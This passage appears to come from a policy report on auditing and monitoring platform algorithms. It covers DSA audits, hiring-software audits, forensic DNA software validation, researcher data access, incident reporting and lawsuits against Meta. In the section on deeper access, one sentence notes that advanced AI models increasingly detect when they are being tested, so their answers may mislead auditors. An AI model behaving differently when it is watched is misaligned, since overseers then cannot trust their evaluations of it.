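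The platforms' own assessments have given auditors little useful material. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, a study by two European civil-society groups, found no substantive progress in how the second round of risk reports dealt with civic discourse and elections. According to EPD, platforms still mostly blamed outsiders for the risks and gave little attention to their own design. Scott and Jahangir's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026) describes a similar example among the early results of the third round. X acknowledged that AI makes sexual images of real people cheaper to produce, but mostly discussed images made elsewhere, although the Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, generated such images without people's consent.

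### Whose standard, and which algorithm?

An auditor has to decide what a vague legal duty requires before she can test whether a platform meets it. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* found that EY largely avoided making such decisions when it audited Facebook. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not provide "opinions of legal interpretation". It copied the wording of the Digital Services Act into its report and, where Meta had defined a term, used Meta's definition. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook takes this to mean at least seven violations in a year, and responds with a 24-hour block. An auditor who accepts that definition can check whether Facebook blocks people after seven violations, but not whether seven is too many.

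Some of the clean opinions on narrow duties also depend on definitions like this. The ban on showing minors ads based on profiling applies only if a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. Solarova and colleagues point out that in the first round, EY accepted Meta's definition of reasonable certainty, which relied on the age users gave. A 13-year-old who claimed to be 19 would count as an adult.

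Auditors were especially cautious about recommender systems. In its YouTube report, EY declined to give any assurance "on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems." Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn. EY did inspect YouTube's code and documentation, and confirmed that the main factors in recommendations matched the ones YouTube had published. This is a useful check on YouTube's honesty, but an accurately described system could still recommend videos that damage public debate.

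Platforms must let users change how a recommender system works for them, but auditors seem to have demanded different amounts of evidence when they tested this duty. KPMG reported that it could not tell whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the year, because it lacked evidence about all the changes to the system, and reached a negative conclusion. EY passed YouTube after comparing recommendations before and after changing the settings. Solarova and colleagues observe that auditors who admitted the limits of their tests reached negative conclusions, while claims with little published support passed. They studied only four reports, without the confidential annexes, so EY may have had better evidence than it published. Still, a reader who compared the two opinions might wrongly conclude that YouTube's controls work better than TikTok's.

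### Auditors whom the client can replace

Auditors also withhold many opinions because the Commission is already investigating the same duty. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises that they should often do so. EY left out 14 provisions in its first Facebook audit for this reason, including the main duties on systemic risk. It argued that the Commission might hold important evidence that EY had not seen.

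Holznagel objects that nothing in Article 37 allows this, and that EY reported full cooperation from Meta. His objection is persuasive, because an official investigation is a good reason to examine a platform more closely. But Albert explains that an auditor might prefer silence because the firm could face legal or professional trouble if it clears a platform and the Commission later finds a violation.

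FTI ignored the industry guidance when it audited X. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had assessed the data risks in a separate document, but never produced the document. FTI also criticized X for counting its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a way to reduce risk. The policy left some borderline posts up while limiting their spread, and leaving them up could also create risk.

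X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the law was unsettled and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO, which withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. X may have had other reasons for the change, and some EU rules on financial audits require companies to change auditors periodically. But other auditors will have noticed that the Act lets a platform replace a critical auditor with one it can expect to withhold its conclusions.

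Researchers use the term "audit-washing" for an audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system. Even an honest audit can do this. If a platform truthfully says that an independent firm audited its compliance, many people will assume that the firm judged its algorithm. The overall opinions under the Act are mostly negative, so platforms can hardly use them to claim a clean record. The greater danger is that a positive opinion on a particular duty will reassure people about something that nobody tested.

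The Commission has shown that it is possible to judge a risk assessment on its substance. In July 2026 it fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). The company also had to submit a plan to fix its breach of the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Its first auditor had given no opinion on those duties. According to Ernicke, in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission found that AliExpress had underestimated how many illegal products were on its platform because it relied on a single measure that covered only part of its moderation.

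An unsafe toy is much easier to identify than a decline in public debate. Inspectors can buy the toy, test it against a safety standard and count how many similar listings remain. Corder also mentions a €200 million fine for Temu over similar violations and an earlier fine for X over transparency. None of the three fines required the Commission to estimate a platform's effect on an election or on users' mental health.

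### Two narrower kinds of audit

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, offers a test of whether audits work well when they cover a single, countable harm rather than broad ones. Employers that use certain kinds of hiring software must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the results. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

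Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. If a tool selected Black women at half the rate of white men, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without violating the law. Employers also have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers their software, which gives those with low ratios a reason to decide that it doesn't.

In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer might not use such software or might have decided that the law did not apply to it. In 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement. The city agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Careful checking could evidently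 reveal some violations, so better enforcement would help, but it would not establish how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

The second example comes from criminal trials. When a crime-scene sample contains DNA from several people, laboratories use software to compare it with a suspect's DNA. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if he hadn't. An American standard, ASB 018, sets out how laboratories should test the software before using it in real cases. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard with five test reports on STRmix, one of the two leading programs.

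These laboratories had an advantage that auditors of social media lack. They could mix DNA from known people and check the software's answers against the truth. All five reports could pass under a lenient reading of the standard, but Jin and colleagues found serious gaps in them:

- An analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong number can spoil the result. In one New York test, analysts guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. Two other laboratories gave the software the true number, which an analyst wouldn't know in a real case.
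- Maryland's laboratory reported false positive rates of up to 1.3 percent and false negative rates of up to 16 percent, and said that the software had performed "as expected". It had not stated in advance what rates would be unacceptable.
- To see whether repeated runs gave consistent answers, Maryland used one four-person sample. New York used eight samples with two to five contributors.
- No laboratory used the errors it found to rule out any type of DNA sample, although setting such limits was a main purpose of the tests.

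The standard's wording made this possible. It directs laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effects of a wrong number of contributors, but it sets no limit on errors. Limits matter in court, because judges have excluded results when a sample fell outside the range a laboratory had tested. In another case, a court counted compliance with the standard in favor of admitting the software's results.

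The study is clearer evidence of what the standard permits than of what it caused, because only one of the five reports claimed to comply with it and three predated it. Official assessors might also read its requirements more strictly than Jin and colleagues did. A laboratory could fix most of these faults by testing realistic samples and announcing its error limits beforehand. Social media auditors could also announce error limits beforehand for some duties, but they can't create a society with known harms to check their measurements against.

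### What required audits have improved

The best defense of required audits is that they create records, deadlines and public plans for correcting faults. The reports revealed that Facebook allowed seven violations a year before it considered someone a frequent offender, and anyone can now argue that the number is too high. FTI's report also documents X's missing assessments in detail, and that account remains public despite X's change of auditor.

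There are also signs that compliance has improved. KPMG found that the share of opinions on individual duties that were negative fell from 11 percent in the first round to 6 percent in the second. It fell from about 26 to 5 percent for the duty to avoid manipulative design, and to zero for the duties to explain recommender systems and offer an alternative.

These figures probably reflect some improvement, but they exaggerate it if auditors are also withholding more opinions. KPMG's percentages for positive opinions, positive opinions with comments and negative opinions add up to 100, so they leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. Suppose an auditor fails a platform on ten of 100 duties, and the next year a new auditor declines to judge those ten and passes the other 90. The share of negative opinions falls from 10 percent to zero, although the platform has changed nothing.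 X's second audit contained no negative opinions on individual duties. KPMG also audits platforms under the Act, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work.

Results also got worse on some duties. The share of negative opinions rose from 15 to 43 percent for prompt notices about reported content, and from zero to 23 percent for giving priority to reports from approved specialist groups. This may mean that platforms got worse or that auditors became more thorough.

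Clearer rules seem to help both companies and auditors. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, under which a user's stated age is no longer sufficient. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their own practices with the guidelines. Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected that argument and rated it noncompliant on protecting minors for the second year running. So an auditor can judge a broad duty once a regulator has turned part of it into specific steps. An audit still can't force a company to take those steps, and checking visitors' ages doesn't measure how pornography affects the teenagers who see it anyway.

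### What deeper access would add

Most outside researchers have only black-box access, which means they can give a system inputs and observe its outputs. In a 2024 paper on AI audits, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors also need white-box access to a model's internal workings and outside-the-box access to things like documentation, training methods and deployment details. White-box access would let auditors search for failures more efficiently and sometimes explain them. Advanced AI models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so an auditor who sees only their answers may get a misleading picture of how they behave in ordinary use.

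Platforms already have to give auditors under the Digital Services Act all relevant data, so lack of access doesn't explain why these auditors avoid judging recommender systems. Outside researchers have more to gain from greater access, and they can now apply for internal data under Article 40.

In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer showed how much one kind of extra access can reveal. They examined about 615,000 lines of code that X had published, starting with the finished timeline and tracing each decision back to the software and data behind it. X's system gathers about 1,700 posts for a user and predicts how likely she is to like each one, reply to it or react in other ways, 15 in all. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

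score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅.

Other rules then adjust the score. The weights determine what the system rewards, but X did not publish the ones it uses, and the released code sets every weight to zero.

Changing the weights in a feed's ranking formula can change which post ranks higher. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a cheerful post and a 0.1 percent chance of replying to it. For an angry post, the chances are 2 percent and 1 percent. If likes and replies each have a weight of 1, the cheerful post scores 0.101 and the angry one 0.030. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, as it did in figures X published in 2023, the scores become 0.127 and 0.290, and the angry post ranks higher. An auditor with the code but not the weights can't tell which of these rankings X's feed produces.

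Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where working code depended on something X had not released. The code shows that the ranking model uses whether an author has a verified account, which anyone can now get by paying for a subscription, but it doesn't show how much difference this makes. In 2023, the code visibly multiplied verified authors' scores by two or four. The current code also uses Grok to label posts as spam or low quality, without defining either term. Another 36 settings looked like missing information but belonged to parts of the system that no longer run.

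Their findings would help a regulator ask X for the right data. If X handed over every weight, model and log, an auditor could work out why a post reached a particular user, and perhaps which posts that user would have seen under different settings. But the auditor would have to keep up with a system that keeps changing. In 2023 Elon Musk said that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the company has made only two substantive updates to the public code since its first release.

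Even complete access would not show auditors what would have happened under a different algorithm. Without access to X's code, Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment that measured how its algorithm changed people's opinions. Bekavac and Mayer had the code but could not determine how any part of it affected what users see, let alone what they believe. The two methods would work best together. If auditors reading the code suspected that the weight on replies was making feeds angrier, X could change that weight for a random group of users and measure the result. That experiment would still miss effects that had already become permanent or that reached the comparison group through other people.

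## Monitoring after release: data access, incident reports and testimony

Auditors under Article 37 check a platform once a year, while monitoring continues as people use the system. Researchers study the platform's own records, regulators collect reports of harm, and affected people describe what happened to them. Monitoring can uncover harms that no auditor thought to test for, and researchers could use long-term records to measure some of the harms that develop slowly. So far, monitoring has produced many warnings but few measurements, mainly because companies still control most of the data.

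### Who can get a platform's data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data. According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, they apply directly to the platform for public data, such as posts. For non-public data, they apply to a national regulator, which vets them and then formally requests the data from the platform.

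The non-public data would be more useful for studying the harms that audits miss. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research center, says researchers can request personalized recommendation histories and internal documents, among other things. With a recommendation history, researchers could see what a platform showed a real user instead of guessing from a simulated account.

To qualify for data access, researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must show that they can keep the data secure, that they need the data for the period requested, and that the project will help people understand systemic risks in the EU and the measures against them. They must also publish their results free of charge.

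The process for giving researchers access to non-public data opened in October 2025. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had still not approved any by mid-September, as reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller.

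*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one of the rejections. A three-person team from two Dutch universities wanted to study whether paid influencers and live streams had unfairly boosted candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for posts, content that users had reported, records of videos shared outside the app, and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. They applied through the Dutch regulator on the day the portal opened. But TikTok's European base is in Ireland, so the decision belonged to the Irish regulator, which rejected the application in February 2026 on five of the seven criteria. It did not accept their proof that they were researchers because the documents were not in one of its official languages.

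Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves more than the regulator. They treated the application like a grant proposal, but it was a legal procedure that required their universities' lawyers and data security staff. They also lacked guidance that later applicants have. Still, two of the three had taken part in a pilot project on Article 40, so the rules must have been hard to follow even for well-prepared people. Even after a successful application, the platform can appeal, ask for changes to the request or go to mediation, according to Mondaq's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

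Researchers have had more success getting public data, though results vary by platform. X has rejected about three quarters of requests, while TikTok has approved about three quarters. The Commission's fine against X was partly about this kind of access. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, the Commission decided that platforms may not restrict research by charging for access, or refuse people just because they don't belong to an institution. It also rejected X's practice of turning down researchers from outside the EU.

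### After the free tools closed

Researchers used to get a lot of public data without a legal right to it. Twitter offered academics a free interface for downloading posts until 2023, and Meta ran CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, until 2024. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) argues that researchers now have fewer ways to produce independent evidence while demand for it is growing. For example, Meta agreed in August 2026 to introduce default time limits for American teenagers as part of a legal settlement that still needs court approval, and Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check whether such measures work.

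The old tools were quick to use, but companies could shut them down whenever they wanted. They mainly covered what people posted, not what each user saw. Article 40 provides a right to much more revealing data, but nobody has yet managed to use it, so it is a poor replacement for the tools that worked.

A September 2026 report by a British taskforce on data access (lead author Boutopoulou) recommends developing three routes together. The first is scraping, in which researchers use software to copy public pages. The taskforce wants clearer guidance from regulators soon and legal protection for public-interest scraping later. The second is data donation, in which people obtain their own records from a platform and give them to researchers. The third and most ambitious is an independent body, established by law, that would obtain data the other methods can't reach. The Data (Use and Access)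 Act 2025 already contains powers to create a system of access for online safety research, but the new body's funding, governance and technical design are still undecided.

These routes would complement one another, as the taskforce says. Donated records can show what appeared in a particular person's feed, which scraping can't, but volunteers may differ from other users, and their files may have gaps like those that Mosnar and colleagues found in TikTok's data. An independent body could avoid both problems, but it will take the longest to set up.

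### Following the same people for years

A viewing history shows what a teenager saw, but not whether it made her ill. To study harms that develop slowly, researchers have to link people's viewing histories to later information about them, such as yearly surveys, school results or medical records.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 teenagers are depressed one year, and 100 the next. In anonymous surveys, nothing seems to have changed. Linked records might show that 50 of the original 100 recovered and 50 others became depressed. Researchers could then look at what the newly depressed teenagers had watched in the preceding months and compare them with similar teenagers who stayed well. That would show whether the viewing or the depression came first, but not what caused the depression.

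Random assignment would deal with that problem, and platforms already use it constantly to test new features. Bruns notes that researchers have asked for data from these tests. Most are probably too short to reveal slow harms, but a platform could run a longer one. Suppose it gives a random 1 percent of a million new users, or 10,000 people, a chronological feed for five years. If half of them agree to yearly surveys, and researchers recruit another 5,000 from the users with the ordinary feed, the study could detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations.

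This study would estimate Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), the full effect that switch-off experiments miss, because everyone in it would be new to the platform. It would still miss effects that spread through friends, and its estimate could be misleading if unhappy users were more likely to stop answering surveys. Article 40 covers only data that a platform holds, so researchers also couldn't use it to order such an experiment.

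Linked records are also dangerous to keep. A leaked file that combined a girl's viewing history with her medical records could harm her more than the app did. Strict vetting is therefore reasonable, even though it slows research.

### Learning from drug safety

Reports of individual cases arrive much sooner than the results of a five-year study. Medicine has relied on them since the 1960s, when several countries set up reporting systems after the thalidomide disaster. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects to a national agency without having to prove that the drug caused them.

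Incident reporting works best when the harm is unusual. Thalidomide, which pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused babies to be born with missing or shortened limbs. The defect was so rare that a few doctors noticed the pattern from their own cases. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common anyway, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect the drug. The manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a randomized trial confirmed the risk. Depression and loneliness are also common, so a person who experiences them has little reason to suspect an algorithmic system.

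Legal duties to report AI incidents are newer and narrower. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to tell national authorities about serious incidents, generally within 15 days. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

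Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report a harm only if they find a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider can judge whether that link exists when a medical device gives a wrong dose, but it is unlikely to conclude that its software probably caused a particular person's depression. Slow harms like this are the ones that most need reporting, and providers are least likely to find that they meet the test.

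Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it is mainly about catastrophes. Another California law requires companies that run companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service. These figures will be hard to interpret, because a chatbot that is better at recognizing suicidal users will make more referrals.

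Anyone can also submit cases to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news stories. It is useful for learning what can go wrong, but it reflects which failures reach the news more than which are common.

### A warning signal, worked through

Suppose a regulator collects complaints about chatbots and notices that many of those about product X mention self-harm.

| | Mention self-harm | Don't mention it | Total | Share mentioning self-harm |
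|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Product X** | 40 | 160 | 200 | 20% |
| **All other products** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

Dividing 20 percent by 5 percent gives a proportional reporting ratio of 4. Drug-safety analysts commonly investigate when this ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Here the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2.7 to 5.9, so the regulator should read the 40 reports closely and ask the company what it knows.

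But the ratio doesn't measure how often users of X harm themselves, because the regulator doesn't know how many users there are. If X had 10 million users and the other products had 5 million in total, X would have 4 self-harm reports per million users and the others would have 10, so X would have the lower rate despite its ratio of 4. These rates would also leave out any cases that nobody reported.

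The ratio also depends on how many reports concern other problems. If X overcharged its customers and 600 of them reported it, self-harm would account for 40 of its 800 reports, or 5 percent. The ratio would fall to 1 and the warning would disappear, even though the same 40 people had reported self-harm.

The ratio also does not identify a cause. X may encourage self-harm, but people already at risk may prefer it because it is advertised as a good listener. News of one death might also prompt other families to come forward. To choose between these explanations, investigators would need the number of users, the conversations that preceded each incident and a suitable comparison group.

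The company holds most of the information needed to monitor a system after release. According to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the Act's extra rules for the largest services. Those rules include Article 40, on data access. A companion app with 5 million European users would be exempt from them, even if its users became very attached to it.

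### What ordinary users noticed

In September 2020 a PhD student, Colin Madland, posted a picture on Twitter of himself and a Black colleague. The site's automatic preview cropped out the colleague. Other users began testing the software, some by uploading tall images with Barack Obama's face at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other. The preview seemed to show McConnell whichever face was on top. Twitter had tested the software for bias before using it. Shen, DeVos and colleagues argue in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) that these tests missed the problem because people used the software in ways the company had not anticipated. Twitter stopped using the software in May 2021.

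Shen and colleagues also describe a team that spent months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software. After the release, the team learned that the software was labeling mosques and synagogues as churches, an error the developers had not thought to check for.

Users are better at finding a problem than at measuring it. When Twitter's researchers ran a larger test of the cropping software, they found a 4 percent difference from equal treatment in favor of white people over Black people, as users had suspected. They also found an 8 percent difference in favor of women over men, although some users had accused the software of cropping women out.

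Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, collected 17,984 tweets from four such episodes, including the cropping dispute. At least three of the four led to some change or intervention. Tweets that spread the news or expressed anger seemed especially important for getting a response, perhaps more than tweets that tested a theory.

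This is a reason for caution, because an accusation can spread widely and still be wrong. Another of the four episodes began with complaints that the Apple Card gave husbands much higher credit limits than their wives. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no unlawful discrimination. Like the ratio of 4 for product X, the complaints were grounds for an investigation but not enough to predict its result.

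### What people find when researchers ask them to look

Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, paid 21 people to examine search results in three workshops. The participants searched a copy of Wikipedia for "famous doctor", and a language model ranked the results. The model got a perfect score of 1 on a standard measure of how well a ranking puts relevant results first, but participants noticed that the doctors were mostly European men. They also worried about how repeatedly seeing mainly Western sources would affect people's view of the world, which a score for a single search can't measure.

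An expert could also have counted the men, as Matthew Kay and his colleagues did with images of chief executives. So the workshops revealed more about what the relevance score misses than about what experts miss. Their main advantage was that participants chose what to complain about.

For one task, the researchers added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to an unrelated biography, which moved it from 17th place into the top five results for the painkiller Tylenol. An expert might have caught the problem, but the participants accepted the ranking until the researchers had prompted them several times to look more closely. They had been impressed by the model earlier and seem to have stopped checking its work. The group was small and consisted largely of students and university staff, so the study can't show how often the public would make this mistake. But it does suggest that people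 who trust a system are poorly placed to audit it, even when asked to.

Workshop participants can also question whether a system should exist. Some American child-welfare agencies use government records to predict which children are at risk. In 2019 Anna Brown and colleagues reported on workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare, agency employees and service providers. Much of the participants' discomfort with algorithms came from their distrust of the existing child-welfare system, which more accurate predictions would not fix. In 2022 Logan Stapleton and colleagues described seven more workshops, with 35 people who had experienced the system or worked in it. Participants feared that the predictions would make the child-welfare system's problems worse. They suggested using data to support families instead, and proposed some alternatives that needed little or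 no technology.

An accuracy test would not have produced any of these suggestions. But neither study measured how many families the software had harmed, and people who agree to attend a workshop may have stronger views than those who don't.

### A right to test one's own case

Anyone could test Twitter's cropping software by uploading a picture, but a rejected loan applicant usually can't run the bank's software again. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that giving her an explanation is not enough. If the bank tells her that her risk score was 0.73, she still can't check whether the score is right or whether correcting a mistake would change the decision.

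Stewart proposes a right to rerun a decision with different inputs. The applicant could correct her income, or change only her address, and see whether the bank's answer changed. In effect, she could run a paired test on her own application without seeing the code or suing first to obtain evidence.

Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved cases, people who had obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 out of 109, compared with 1 out of 11 for those who had none. Stewart acknowledges that this doesn't show that evidence made the difference, because people with stronger cases may be more likely to obtain it. Stewart also classified all the cases alone and, in borderline ones, counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. This makes the problem worse, because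 such people probably had better cases to begin with.

The 48 unresolved cases add more uncertainty. If every unresolved case without evidence succeeded and every one with evidence failed, the success rate would rise from 9 to 64 percent for cases without evidence and fall from 93 to 72 percent for cases with it. The proposal is easier to defend on grounds of fairness, as Stewart mostly does. A person who loses a home or a job because of a decision should be able to check it, even if it turns out to be right.

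Such a right would not help with every harm. A teenager whose feed has gradually made her unhappy has no single decision to rerun, and neither does a villager attacked because of rumors on a platform she has never used.

### Who does the work, and who controls the data

The AI Now Institute objects that data access rules leave the work of finding harm to people with far fewer resources than the companies. It says the rules assume a large supply of researchers with enough time, money and expertise, and that no such supply exists. It also warns that platforms can act as gatekeepers by defining "researcher" narrowly, claiming a request is too burdensome, or reviewing papers before publication. In August 2021, Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook.

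Experience with Article 40 supports the complaint about resources. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise applicants to involve data protection officers, security specialists and lawyers from the start, but few community groups employ any of them. Applicants must also belong to a research organization, which excludes most journalists, although journalists produced the most consequential audits in the review by Birhane and colleagues.

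The concern about gatekeeping is easier to answer because, as the Weizenbaum Institute points out, national regulators, not platforms, decide who gets non-public data. The fine against X also shows that the Commission will sometimes intervene when a platform obstructs access to public data. But platforms still know much more than anyone else about what data they have. The law requires them to publish data catalogues, but Bruns describes these as superficial so far, and researchers can't easily request data they don't know exists.

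Funding would solve part of the problem. AI Now supports research by affected communities if they get legal protection and enough money to do it. The Commission already charges the largest platforms a fee for supervising them, and lawmakers could add the cost of independent research to that fee. But AI Now is more concerned that governments will treat data access as a substitute for restricting what platforms do, and more money would not remove that risk. A well-funded team might still need five years to show that a feature harms teenagers, and the platform could keep using it in the meantime.

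## Lawsuits and liability

Researchers have to ask a company for most of the data they need, but a court can order the company to produce it. During discovery in a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony, so lawyers can read internal emails and question executives under oath. The results of Project Mercury, Meta's test of a week without Facebook, became public through a lawsuit.

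A court can also examine one plaintiff's life in detail, including her messages, her medical records and what her parents remember. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her and sometimes to change its product.

In most civil cases, a plaintiff only has to show that her claim is more likely true than false. Researchers usually want stronger evidence before they announce an effect, because they would rather miss a real one than report a false one.

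A plaintiff may need expert witnesses, and a judge can stop the jury from hearing them. *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2023) explains that federal judges consider whether an expert's method is testable, how often it errs, whether other specialists have reviewed it and whether the field generally accepts it. Researchers still disagree about how to study the effects of algorithms, so some sound evidence may never reach a jury.

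Many of the legal claims about teenagers and social media rest on negligence, which means harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them. A shop is negligent if it leaves a spill on the floor for hours and a customer slips on it. The customer doesn't have to estimate how many shoppers slip in an average year, but she does have to show that the spill caused her fall. A plaintiff who blames a feed for a teenager's depression must likewise show that the feed caused it, which is much harder.

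### General and specific causation

General causation is about whether a product can cause a kind of harm. For example, decades of research show that smoking can cause lung cancer. Specific causation is about whether the product harmed a particular plaintiff. A smoker with lung cancer who also worked with asbestos has to show that smoking contributed to her own illness.

Statistics can help with specific causation. Let R be the risk among people who use a product, divided by the risk among otherwise identical people who don't. If the product only adds cases, the share of users' cases that it caused is

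(R − 1)/R.

A product is more likely than not to have caused a particular person's harm only if it more than doubles the risk of that harm, so some American courts look for evidence that the product at least doubles the risk.

In the earlier example, a severe harm affects 10 users in 100,000 regardless of the platform, and the platform causes one more case. R is 1.1, and the platform caused one case in 11, or about 9 percent. If statistics were the only evidence, all 11 people would lose in court, and a platform with a billion users would pay nothing for the 10,000 injuries it caused. If the platform instead added 15 cases to the usual 10, all 25 people could win, including the 10 it had not harmed.

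Evidence about individual plaintiffs can help to distinguish those harmed by an app from those who would have become ill without it. A girl who was healthy until an app began showing her hundreds of dieting videos has a better case than one who was already ill when she joined. But timing can mislead, because eating disorders and depression often begin in adolescence anyway.

### What insiders revealed

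Much of the evidence against Meta first came from its own staff. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to regulators and the *Wall Street Journal*. One slide about Instagram read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that for 11 of the survey's 12 problems, girls who had the problem said more often that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Both sides relied on teenagers' own opinions about what had caused their feelings, without a comparison group. The slide is therefore weak evidence that Instagram harms girls, but good evidence that someone had warned the company it might. The warning matters in a negligence case because reasonable care depends partly on what a company knows.

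Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who later returned as a consultant, cited a different kind of measure at a Senate hearing in 2023. He said that in an internal survey, about one in eight Instagram users under 16 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. He also testified at the states' trial against Meta in August 2026. Jurors heard that internal studies had found much higher rates of harmful experiences among young users than Meta acknowledged publicly, according to Michigan Public (2026).

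Two very different rates can both accurately describe the same harm. Suppose 0.05 percent of the posts that people see contain bullying, and a teenager sees 1,000 posts a week. If the bullying is spread at random, her chance of seeing at least one such post that week is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. An auditor would find a published figure of 0.05 percent correct, but a parent would probably care more about the 39 percent.

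### Two verdicts in March 2026

Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs have therefore sued over the platforms' design, including endless scrolling, and over what companies said about safety.

On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. The state had accused the company of misleading people about how safe children were on its platforms. In August, a judge in the same case ordered Meta to make some design changes.

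A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports. The verdict was for $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Under California law, she had to show that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, but not the only cause.

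In June the judge rejected Meta and Google's request to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

The Los Angeles jury could be right about this woman even if social media has almost no effect on the average teenager, because a minority can be badly harmed without changing the average much. But a verdict about one person can't show how many others are like her. Her case was a bellwether, a trial that helps both sides estimate what many similar claims are worth, but not how common the harm is.

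### The states against Meta

A large group of states sued Meta in federal court in October 2023. According to the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the states alleged that the company had ensnared young people, misled the public about the dangers, and collected data from children under 13 in violation of federal privacy law. Meta disputed the claims. The claims of the first four states, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, went to trial in Oakland on August 18, 2026.

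To prove deception, the states had to compare what Meta said with what it knew. For example, they questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app. Michigan Public reports that they accused him of promoting it publicly even though very few teenagers used it. A jury could decide whether the promotion was misleading without deciding whether Instagram had made anyone depressed.

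On August 26, before the jury reached a verdict, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories for up to $17.1 billion over ten years, without admitting wrongdoing. By default, teenagers will have a combined daily limit on Facebook and Instagram and a block at night, which only a parent can lift. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by similar duties and comparable payments, both restrictions will tighten and Meta will pay more.

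| | Agreed now | If the rivals are bound too |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Total payments | About $12 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

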